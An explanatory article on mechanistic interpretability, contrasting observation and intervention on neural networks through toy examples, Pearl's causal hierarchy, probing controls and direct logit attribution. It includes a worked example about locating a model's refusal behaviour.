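# Observing and intervening on neural networks: what each can show about how they ordinarily work

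## What it means to observe a network and to intervene on it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A language model, for instance, takes the opening of a sentence and computes a score for every word that could come next. The arithmetic uses two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network computes the activations along the way for each particular input. No programmer chooses the weights, so nobody knows in advance what procedure they encode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The paper surveys mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to find out what models learn.

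Researchers observe a trained network by running it unchanged and recording its inputs, activations, weights or outputs. They intervene on it by overwriting an activation with a value that the network did not compute, letting the rest of the computation run, and seeing how the output changes. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), techniques that measure activations "without altering them" generate hypotheses, and interventions test those hypotheses.

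Researchers mostly want to know how a network ordinarily operates, that is, how it runs with its own weights and activations on the kind of inputs it normally receives. Interventions have a weakness for this purpose because they test an altered network. Recordings of ordinary operation have a weakness too, since an activation can track the answer closely without helping to produce it.

### The parts of a transformer

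Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first cuts input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept for each token position. Each layer takes the current sum as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back.

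A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If h is the residual stream when it arrives at a layer, the layer computes

m = h + Attention(h)

h_next = m + MLP(m)

and passes h_next on. Unrolled over all the layers, the final stream is the starting vector plus everything that every attention module and every MLP has added on the way. Barez and colleagues call this view central to the field, because it splits the whole computation into contributions from separate components.

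The attention module consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and only these heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the residual stream by a separate weight matrix for each. It compares the query with the keys at the current and all earlier positions, converts the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. The head then multiplies this average by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Because heads in this kind of language model use only the current and earlier positions, activations at one position never depend on later tokens.

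The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry (the original transformer used ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons.

After the last layer, the network rescales the final stream and multiplies it by one more matrix to produce the logits, which are scores for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts them into probabilities. Researchers usually measure the effect of an intervention by comparing two logits. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", they might subtract the logit for "Rome" from the logit for "Paris" to get the logit difference.

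Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each module, an operation called layer normalisation, and the scale depends on everything in the stream. For a fixed input the scale is a single number, as Barez and colleagues explain, so the sum still splits into contributions, each multiplied by that number. An intervention can change the number, which slightly changes the contributions of components that were not intervened on. Current models also use variants of attention and MLPs, which still add their results to a residual stream. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many MLPs.

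### A causal model with nothing left to guess

Statisticians who study cause and effect have a standard way to describe a system like this, called a structural causal model. Some of its variables are set from outside, and the model gives a function for computing each of the rest from other variables. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study of a language model with 7 billion weights, describes a transformer directly in this form. The prompt is set from outside, the activations and logits are computed from it, and the graph of that computation is the causal graph.

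Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a small case that shows what an intervention does to such a model. A network takes an input X and computes

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂).

The notation do(H₁ := v) means that the researcher replaces the function f₁ with the fixed value v, so H₁ no longer depends on X. The functions f₂ and f₃ stay the same, and the output becomes f₃(f₂(v)). In general, everything upstream of the overwritten activation keeps its natural value and everything downstream is recomputed. If v is the value the network would have computed anyway, nothing changes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of an intervention as some measure of the output, such as the logit difference, on the normal run minus the same measure under do(z := v), where z is the overwritten activation. The size of the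 effect depends on v, which may be zero, an average, or a value copied from a run on another input.

Fixing an activation at a constant is a hard intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a formal theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated network, also defines soft interventions, which replace the function that computes an activation with a different one. For example, a researcher might add a fixed vector to whatever the network computed. In both cases, the later layers receive a value that the earlier layers did not produce.

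Someone doing causal analysis on a neural network is in a position that McGrath and colleagues call "almost the opposite" of the usual one. An economist who writes down a structural causal model is guessing at most of the functions, and cannot rerun last year with a different interest rate to check them. Neuroscientists are only somewhat better placed, since they can record from a limited number of neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, with noise. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* contrasts this with artificial networks, where it is not unusual to record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, and where researchers can return to the same neurons later and find them unchanged. The connections are also easier to study. *Visualizing Weights* points out that even a finished connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which that neuroscientists are working towards, would only show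 which weights are not zero, and would leave open whether a connection excites or inhibits, and by how much. An artificial network's weights are stored in a file that gives the sign and size of each one.

Runs also repeat exactly, although a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Part of this variation comes from sampling, in which the program around the network draws the next token at random from the probabilities. This happens after the network computes the logits, so it is outside the causal model. But Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services vary even when they always take the top-scoring token. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, traces this to computer arithmetic, in which the order of addition slightly affects the sum. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the order changes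 with the size of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem. Switching off this variable batching fixes the problem but makes processing much slower, which matters much less to a researcher with a few thousand prompts than to a company with millions of users.

Researchers lack a readable account of the network, and they would learn little from a list of several billion multiplications. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* likens the weights to a compiled program, which is complete and exact but almost impossible to follow as it stands. Geiger and colleagues go further and accept that, in an obvious sense, "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a deep learning model.

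### Two networks that look the same from outside

Two toy networks show what we can and cannot learn from recordings. Each has an input x that is always 0 or 1, and two internal units, a and b, that both copy it. The output is y = 2a in network 1 and y = a + b in network 2.

| Run | a | b | y in network 1 | y in network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, undisturbed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1, undisturbed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
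| x = 1 with do(b := 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x = 1 with do(a := 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the undisturbed rows, the two networks have identical activations and outputs. In both, unit b correlates perfectly with y, so a probe (a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations) would predict y from b without error. Yet network 1 does not use b. More data will not help tell the networks apart, because the table already has both possible inputs.

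More than two networks can fit the same recordings. The output has the form y = p·a + q·b, and since a and b are always equal, recordings fix the sum p + q at 2 but not p or q individually. Networks with weights (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (5, −3) all produce the same records. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a general proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine what interventions would do. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding point about probes in neural networks. If the same probe reads the same concept from two models, probing cannot distinguish them, whether or not either uses the concept. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) likewise argues that claims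 about models that reason in their activations rather than in written words often rest on readouts alone, with no demonstration that the structure drives performance.

The intervention in the third row distinguishes the two networks. With x = 1 and b forced to 0, network 1 still outputs 2, while network 2 drops to 1. In the general form, the output under do(b := 0) is p, so one altered run is enough to recover both weights. The intervention creates the state a = 1, b = 0, which neither network reaches on its own. This is harmless here because the output is a plain weighted sum, but it can cause problems in other networks.

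The weights also show whether b affects y, without any altered run. The weight from b to y is 0 in network 1 and 1 in network 2. Multiplying the recorded value of b by this weight gives b's contribution to y in a particular run. When x = 1, that contribution is 0 in network 1 and 1 in network 2. This is observation by any definition, and it distinguishes a unit that takes part in the computation from one whose activity is only correlated with it.

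So the proof about observational data applies to someone who has only the recorded values, as an economist does. Recorded activations alone don't settle what the network uses. Someone who also has the weights knows the functions that produce those activations, and so has the causal model itself. They could in principle calculate the result of every possible intervention, which observation in other sciences doesn't usually allow.

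Calculating an effect by hand quickly becomes impractical in real networks. Only one multiplication separates b from y in the toy case, but dozens of layers of heads and MLPs, many of them nonlinear, can lie between an early neuron in a transformer and the output. A later component may cancel what an earlier one added, so a large weight proves little about the final effect. Running the network with one value overwritten is an easy way to compute that effect.

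### Changing the input and computing gradients

Two common procedures are hard to classify as either observation or intervention. The more common one is to change the prompt. A researcher swaps "Paris" for "Rome", or a man's name for a woman's, and compares the results. Joshi and colleagues list this as an intervention, do(x = x′), separately from overwriting an activation. Mueller and colleagues also count methods that intervene on the inputs as causal. The comparison does show cause and effect, because the researcher sets the prompt and the output responds to it. But the network itself computed every internal value in both runs from the prompt it was given, so the researcher has intervened on the input and only observed what happens inside.

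In the toy networks, changing x from 1 to 0 changes a and b together, so we can't tell the two networks apart by changing the input. Changing one word of a real prompt likewise changes many activations at once, and the change in output reflects their combined effect.

Observation can still reveal a lot when the inputs vary somewhat independently. Suppose that a copies one input, b copies another, and the two inputs nearly always agree. Eventually an example will have a = 1 and b = 0. Network 1 then outputs 2 and network 2 outputs 1, the same numbers that do(b := 0) gave, but without any intervention. Joshi and colleagues describe the limit of this approach for sentiment and topic, saying that nobody can test whether a model treats them separately without cases in which one changes and the other does not.

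Gradients are harder to classify. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output would change if that activation moved by a tiny amount. Computing it takes a normal run and then a pass backwards through the same functions, and no activation is changed. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by asking "Is the system manipulated, or only observed?", and they therefore class gradient methods with probes, as evidence of association. This describes the procedure correctly but understates what the gradient can show. In the toy networks, the gradient of y with respect to b is 0 in network 1 and 1 in network 2, so it distinguishes two networks that no probe can tell apart. It can do this because the backward pass runs through the weights, and so calculates, from observation alone, what a very small intervention would do.

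For larger interventions, the gradient only estimates the effect, sometimes poorly. For example, a unit might output b − 0.5 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. At b = 0 the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of changing b is also 0, but setting b to 1 raises the output to 0.5.

### Ordinary inputs as well as ordinary internals

A run can be unusual even when nobody changes the network's internals, because the input itself may be unusual. Suppose both toy networks have a third unit, c, equal to x − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and y also depends on c. On the inputs 0 and 1, c is 0, so the table above doesn't change. When x = 3, c is 2 and the output changes. The network computes these values with its own weights, but this run shows nothing about how it handles 0 and 1. Similarly, a string of random characters, or a prompt optimised to produce a strange effect, may make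 a language model compute in ways that it doesn't on ordinary text.

Ordinary operation therefore also restricts the inputs, and the restriction is vague until someone says which inputs are meant. For interventions, Asiaee asks that every reported score be an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. A purely observational claim needs a stated distribution of inputs just as much. The web pages a chatbot was trained on, its conversations with customers and the fill-in-the-blank sentences of a research dataset are three different populations, and a head that matters in one may have no effect in another.

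The specification also includes how often each input occurs. A rare input is still ordinary if the network receives it in normal use. If x = 1 occurred once in a million runs, a and b would most likely be 0 in all of a thousand recordings, and a researcher could easily conclude that neither unit did anything.

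## Matching a claim to the evidence it needs

Anyone making a claim about a network needs to specify which inputs it covers and what kind of question it answers. "Refusal is decodable from layer 12" and "layer 12 causes refusal" can concern the same prompts and activations, but they require different experiments.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted such questions into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. Association, or seeing, concerns which values occur together in recorded data. It is written P(y | h), the probability of output y among the runs where an activation happens to equal h. Intervention, or doing, concerns what follows when somebody sets the activation to a value v, written P(y | do(h := v)). A counterfactual, or imagining, concerns what the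 outcome of one past case would have been if h had been v instead. Each level requires more detailed information than the one below, according to *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008).

A drug trial illustrates the difference between an intervention and a counterfactual. Suppose doctors give a drug to a random half of their patients, and half of each group recovers. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. Both explanations predict the same records and the same trial result. But a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway under the first explanation and lived without the drug under the second. The trial can't show which is true, because doctors can't see how the same patient would fare both with and without the drug.

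### What the weights settle and what they leave open

The general result behind this example is the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states formally. For a true causal model M*, a higher level of the hierarchy "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches M* at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. The theorem says that the models for which this happens have measure zero, which roughly means that a model picked at random has no chance of being one of them. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion using topology. It shows that causal inference without substantive assumptions works only for a "meager" set of models, a technical term for a negligible set.

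The theorem doesn't limit a researcher who also has the weights, and who can therefore compute the effect of any specified edit.

Intervening on a network can also answer counterfactual questions about a particular run. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) describes three standard steps for answering such questions. Abduction uses the observed case to estimate the hidden background factors, action makes the change, and prediction computes the new outcome with those factors held fixed. Doctors can get stuck at abduction because they can't see what made one patient different from another. In a network, the prompt and the weights determine every activation, so there is nothing to estimate. The researcher reruns the same prompt with one activation changed, reusing the same random draws if the output involves sampling.

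Joshi and colleagues take a stricter view. They write that activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, performs only the action step and lacks the structural model that the other two steps require. This seems too strict for raw activations, since the network is its own structural model, but the objection is much stronger for claims about concepts. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher asks what it would have written if its layer 5 activation had been the one from "The Colosseum is in". If the patched run outputs "Rome", that answers the researcher's question. It doesn't show that the model would have written "Rome" if it had been wrong only about the tower's location, because the copied vector may carry a lot of other information about the Colosseum.

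The weights don't specify which high-level variable an activation stands for. An activation vector is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, none of them labelled "location" or "refusal". *Neural Causal Abstractions* proves a version of the hierarchy theorem for simple high-level models that summarise detailed low-level ones. Apart from exceptions of measure zero, a summary that matches all the observations isn't guaranteed to match the interventions. Researchers can test a summary by intervening on the network, but they first have to decide which edit to the numbers counts as changing "location".

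### One question about refusal at three levels

Joshi and colleagues illustrate all three levels with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. A researcher runs a set of prompts, records the activation vector h at some layer, and marks whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied (y = 0).

At the level of association, the researcher tests whether h predicts refusal, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, refusal is decodable from this layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes or represents refusal. An earlier layer may encode something else that affects both h and the refusal. For instance, it might detect the word "bomb", which triggers the refusal by one route and changes h by another.

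At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces h with a fixed value h̃ and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). If the refusal rate changes, intervening at this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, since edits elsewhere might have the same effect, or that the edit will work on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

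The counterfactual starts from a single failure, in which the model received a jailbreak prompt x₀, computed h₀ and complied. The researcher looks for a value h̃ that would have made the model refuse that prompt. If rerunning the prompt with h̃ produces a refusal, the edit would have caused refusal in this run, though it may not on another jailbreak. Such a value may be easy to find. Copying in the whole vector from a run where the model refused could be enough, but that would reveal little about why it complied with x₀.

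The interventional and counterfactual questions can have different answers, even in a network that anyone can rerun. Suppose an edit turns ten refusals into compliance and ten compliant answers into refusals. The refusal rate stays the same, so comparing averages shows no effect, even though the edit changed twenty answers. To detect these changes, a researcher has to compare the answers to each prompt with and without the edit.

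### Estimands and identifiability

Statisticians call the exact quantity that would answer a question the estimand. For the interventional question about refusal, the estimand could be

p(y = 1 | do(h := h̃)) − p(y = 1),

the change in the refusal rate over a stated set of prompts. A probe's accuracy on the same layer is a different estimand, and a good estimate of it is not a rough estimate of this one.

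An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence and the stated assumptions determine a single value for it. Suppose a model refuses half the prompts, and a probe on h predicts every refusal correctly. The researcher plans to overwrite h with its average over the prompts where the model complied, and the estimand is the resulting change in the refusal rate. If h drives refusal, the rate might fall from 50% to zero, making the estimand −50 percentage points. If h only reflects something upstream, the rate stays at 50% and the estimand is 0. Both possibilities fit the recordings, so the recordings alone don't identify the estimand, but running the model on a batch of prompts with h overwritten does.

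Suppose the answer is −50 points. Many explanations of refusal predict that number. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet because only one is magnetised. Repeating the old test on more prompts measures the −50 more precisely, but separating the explanations that predict it requires a different kind of test.

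### How published claims outrun their evidence

Joshi and colleagues pair common methods with the claims researchers use them to support. One method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild an activation vector from a few directions, called features, drawn from a large learned list. Researchers often have a language model write a short description of each feature. Others look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections thought to carry out some behaviour. They test it by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average or another uninformative value. Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations to push behaviour one way, for instance towards politeness.

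| Method | What researchers often claim | What the method shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model computes with this concept | A classifier can predict the concept from the activation |
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are the model's unique set of concepts | One sparse set of directions rebuilds the activations well |
| Written description of a feature | The feature stands for the concept described | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text |
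| Circuit discovery | This circuit is the key to the behaviour | Ablating it changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |
| Steering | The model represents the concept along this direction | Adding the direction changes the behaviour |

Feature descriptions need particular caution, since Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which they scored well even on random structure.

Claude Opus 4.5 annotated 186 claims from 50 papers to estimate how often a claim's wording implies a higher level of evidence than its method provides. This was true of 53.5% of the 185 claims it could score. For 12.4%, the wording was two levels higher, as when a probing result is reported as "the model encodes X".

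These percentages are uncertain. When several language models classified the same claims using a fixed set of instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, with Claude Opus 4.5 itself at 42%. The paper also treats the word "encodes" inconsistently. The annotators' codebook assigns it to the highest level, while the checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. By the checklist, the probing result above has no gap. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how a reader could interpret the wording, and that it isn't evidence against the findings.

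Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examine whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Two such assumptions for activation patching are that the patch doesn't switch on a parallel route that is normally idle, and that the chosen components account for every causal route to the behaviour. A patch can produce a large change in the logit difference even if both are false. Lin and Liu object that papers offer the large change as support for a causal claim without separately stating the claim's assumptions, a habit they call validation-metric substitution.

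A single coder went through ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and recorded four things about each:

- **The abstract's claim.** None made an explicit causal claim and gave its basis. Two made one without a basis, and eight only implied one.
- **Assumptions in the main text.** None had a section devoted to them. Six discussed them in part and four didn't state them.
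- **Tests that could prove an assumption wrong.** None had a full test, three had a partial one and seven had nothing.
- **Validation-metric substitution.** Five did it, three did it in part and two avoided it. Both of the papers that avoided it were studies of how these methods fail.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that their counts don't estimate rates for the whole field, because they picked the ten papers deliberately. They then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who again found no dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. The coders also disagreed often enough that the number of papers with substitution is 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolve the disagreements.

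The lack of a dedicated section is a fairly mild fault, since a good control experiment can test an assumption that nobody has listed. It is more worrying that the coder found no such test in seven out of ten papers.

### When several explanations fit the same behaviour

A series of posts called "Which Circuit is it?" shows that even a tiny network can have rival explanations. The network takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, has two hidden layers of two neurons each, and learned to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. It is small enough to list every subcircuit, meaning every choice of which neurons and connections to keep. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four input combinations. The two leading candidates were still hard to tell apart when the experimenters added noise to the inputs or used values far outside the normal range, such as (0, 10).

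Interventions were of limited help. The experimenters set neurons shared by the subcircuit and the full network to values from their normal range, and checked whether the two outputs changed in the same way. Subcircuit 34 followed the full network slightly better than subcircuit 44. Extreme values were less useful. Most subcircuits passed that test, probably because the neurons' activation function flattens out at the extremes. The experimenters also intervened on neurons outside each subcircuit, which shouldn't matter if the explanation is complete. Normal values had little effect, but both candidates failed when the values were extreme.

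*comparing across possible worlds*, the fourth post, swaps activations between a "clean" run and a "corrupted" run on a different input. Two of its scores come from patching the subcircuit's own neurons. Sufficiency measures whether their clean activations restore the clean output in the corrupted run, and necessity measures whether their corrupted activations destroy it in the clean run. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on both. The other two scores come from patching everything outside the subcircuit, and on these subcircuit 34 alone ranked highest. But several versions of subcircuit 34, with the same neurons and different connections, all scored the same, so the tests identified a set of neurons but not the connections between them. The network had only four hidden neurons, so the experimenters could try every option.

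*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (September 2026) gives a more realistic case, using images of three handwritten digits in coloured ink. If the first digit is below 5, it selects the left of the other two digits; otherwise it selects the right. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, high digits are close to red and low ones close to green, so a network can get every label right from colour alone. Image classifiers trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers' answers differed from the shape-based answer 26% of the time, because they had learned to use colour.

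More images of the same kind wouldn't have exposed this, and the paper proves a lower bound on the error that remains. Suppose two models fit all the observations but disagree on a share r of the permitted interventions. Any single set of predictions must be wrong about at least r/2 of the interventions for one of the models, because it can match only one of them wherever they disagree. More data of the same kind doesn't lower the bound, since both models fit all of it. But with different data, in which one digit in ten had a random colour, the error on edited images fell to 3% as the training set grew.

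The paper also proposes a method for choosing interventions. It starts with every candidate model that fits the observations, finds an intervention for which two candidates predict different results, runs it on the real system, and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. It stops when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every permitted intervention up to a chosen size. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate predicts the results of all those interventions correctly, including the ones nobody ran. In fifteen test networks, this took an average of 13.6 image edits per image. The true model was among the original candidates for 96% of the images, and for those images the guarantee always held, within a small tolerance.

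The condition about the list matters a great deal. Three further networks had an internal unit that tracked the pointer digit but did nothing, like the idle unit b in the two-unit example. In every candidate model, this unit controlled the selection, so all the candidates gave the same prediction for what setting it would do. The procedure tests only predictions that differ between candidates, so it never tested this one. When the permitted interventions included setting this unit, up to 97% of runs ended in a false guarantee. Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees, so it is worth testing some predictions that all the candidates share. These networks were also built with one unit per digit, whereas in most networks a researcher would first have to find where such a variable is.

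### The least evidence for six common claims

The word "sufficient" causes some confusion in this literature. Joshi and colleagues call a component sufficient if altering it shifts the output, but such a component may not be able to produce the behaviour. For example, unplugging a radio stops the music, although the plug can't play music. The table uses the stronger sense, in which a sufficient component can produce the behaviour. Every row assumes a stated set of inputs.

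| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The property **is decodable** from this activation | Recordings are enough. A probe predicts the property on inputs that it wasn't trained on, and does clearly better than the same kind of probe trained on random labels. |
| The activation **is used** | Changing only this activation changes the output, or a calculation from the weights shows that it would. To say that the network uses a *concept*, the edit must also leave other concepts alone. |
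| The component **is necessary** | Removing it makes the behaviour fail on individual prompts as well as on average, and with more than one choice of replacement value. |
| The component **is sufficient** | The behaviour survives when the component keeps its activation and the rest of the network gets activations from runs without the behaviour. |
| This **is the mechanism** | The component is necessary and sufficient, the explanation correctly predicts interventions that played no part in finding it, and a serious search finds no rival that passes the same tests. |
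| The explanation **predicts behaviour on new inputs** | Recordings are enough. The predictions hold on inputs from the new population that played no part in building the explanation. The explanation may still be wrong about the cause. |

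## Reading a network's internals without changing them

Two of the six claims in that table need only recordings. A third, that the network uses an activation, can sometimes be settled by a calculation from the weights. Researchers can get such evidence from an unaltered network in several ways, and each needs its own precautions.

### Probes and their controls

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the middle layers of a language model carry information about whether a film review is positive. She runs the model on labelled reviews, records the activation vector h at one layer for each review, and trains a probe to predict the label from h. Most probes are linear, meaning they learn a direction u and a threshold, and predict "positive" when the dot product u·h exceeds the threshold. She then measures the probe's accuracy on reviews she kept out of training.

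High accuracy could mean that the activations carry the information, or that the probe has learned the task itself. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this tension and several baselines proposed to deal with it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control labels, where each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. If the probe succeeds, it must have memorised the words, so high accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Voita and Titov (2020) instead measure effort, as the number of bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

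Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, with the same architecture and random weights, shows how much of the accuracy comes from the network's training. A simple classifier that uses only the words of the review shows whether the researcher needed the network at all. Suppose the probe gets 90% of new reviews right, the same probe on the untrained copy gets 74%, and a classifier that only counts words gets 85%. The probe does much better than guessing, which would get 50%, but using the activations adds only 5 points over counting words.

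The activations can't contain more information about the review than the review does, because the network computed them from it. A probe measures how much of that information a simple classifier can extract, so the result depends on the choice of classifier as well as on the network. The result is still worth knowing, since later layers also have to extract whatever information they use.

Much of the early work on probes studied BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Researchers recovered whole parse trees from its activations. They also found that parts of speech were readable in earlier layers than the roles words play in a sentence's meaning, which is roughly the order in which older hand-built software processed text. None of this showed that BERT used parse trees. As Ferrando and colleagues stress, an accurate probe establishes a correlation between activations and labels.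 A probe would read the label accurately from unit b in the toy network, even though that unit is idle. Information can also stay in the residual stream because no later layer removed it.

Researchers had a similar dispute about whether attention weights, the proportions in which a head averages the positions it reads from, show which words mattered. Jain and Wallace (2019) and Bastings and Filippova (2020) challenged that reading, and researchers came to regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations. One problem is that the weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less to the stream than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. Later measures account for vector size, and some have compared well with gradient and perturbation methods on text classification benchmarks. Whether attention patterns can predict a network's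 behaviour is a separate question.

### Finding explanations in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately ran many tests without correcting for the number, so the standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a BERT model whose weights were all random. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for correlations between the sentiment label and the main directions of variation in each layer. Several correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

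The correlations are easy to dismiss. About one in twenty useless directions will pass a 5% test by chance, and according to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because more data or a stricter threshold may not remove it. A random network still maps different words to different vectors, so a probe can learn which vectors go with "terrible" and which with "wonderful", using information that is present in the vectors but didn't come from training the network.

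*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on B randomised networks as well as on the trained one. If T is the score in question, for example the probe's accuracy, then the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If two match it, p is 3/21, or about 0.14. In the paper, applying such a test to probing made some of the discoveries disappear and the remaining effects much smaller.

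A researcher can also reset a single block, use a checkpoint from partway through training, or shuffle the labels instead of randomising the whole network. Each variant tests something slightly different. Resetting one block, for instance, tests whether that block's training mattered. The paper calls even the full test a low bar. A finding that passes has something to do with training, but several incompatible explanations might pass equally well.

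Interventions have the same weakness. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for explanations of toy networks and found many incompatible ones for the same behaviour, including in networks with random weights. So a randomised network is a useful control for circuit analysis and patching too.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

Direct logit attribution shows how much each component of a network adds to the score for a particular answer. It uses only the network's own weights, whereas a probe adds an outside classifier.

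The method relies on the residual stream being a sum. At the last position, the final stream is r = x + o₁ + o₂ + …, where x is the starting vector and each o is what one head or MLP wrote. The network divides r by a scale s and takes the dot product with a vector u_w, the column of the output matrix that belongs to token w. Since a dot product distributes over a sum,

logit(w) = (r / s)·u_w = (x·u_w)/s + (o₁·u_w)/s + (o₂·u_w)/s + …

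Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit. Some versions of the final normalisation also subtract the average entry and multiply by learned weights. Ferrando and colleagues note that the normalisation is linear apart from the scale, so these extra steps don't affect the argument.

A single logit is hard to interpret, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A component that raises the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" by 3 each doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. Researchers therefore usually measure how much each component contributes to the logit difference, which here is the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit.

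In a small example, the stream has two entries and starts at zero. The output vectors are (5, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 5) for "Rome". Three components write the vectors in the table, which add up to (7, 1). The scale is the root mean square of the sum's entries, √((49 + 1)/2) = 5.

| Component | Vector written | Added to "Paris" | Added to "Rome" | Added to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (4, 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
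| Head B | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| MLP | (4, −1) | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 7 | 1 | 6 |

The MLP favours "Paris" most strongly, and head B favours "Rome".

A researcher can also use these numbers to calculate the direct effect of removing a component without running the intervention. Without head A's vector, the final stream is (7, 1) − (4, 1) = (3, 0). If the scale stays at 5, the logits are 3 and 0, and the difference falls from 6 to 3. This drop equals the 3 in head A's row because subtracting o from r subtracts (o·u_w)/s from the logit.

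This is exact only if the scale stays fixed. If the network recomputed the scale for (3, 0), it would divide by about 2.1 instead of 5, and the logit difference would rise to about 7.1. The example exaggerates the problem. A real stream has hundreds or thousands of entries and well over a hundred contributors, so one head usually changes the scale only slightly.

Direct logit attribution also leaves out a component's effects through later layers. Suppose the MLP reads head A's output, and that it writes (4, −1) with head A present but would write (1, 0) without it. Fully removing head A then leaves (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1), and with the scale still at 5 the logit difference is −1. The difference has fallen by 7, with 3 from head A's direct effect and 4 from its effect through the MLP. In the attribution table, those 4 points are included in the MLP's contribution. Later components can also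 offset a removal, which is called self-repair.

The method is therefore most informative about components near the end of the network, whose output few later layers can use. A small number in the table doesn't show that a component is unimportant. An early head may write almost nothing in the direction of "Paris" and still be essential, because a later head depends on its output.

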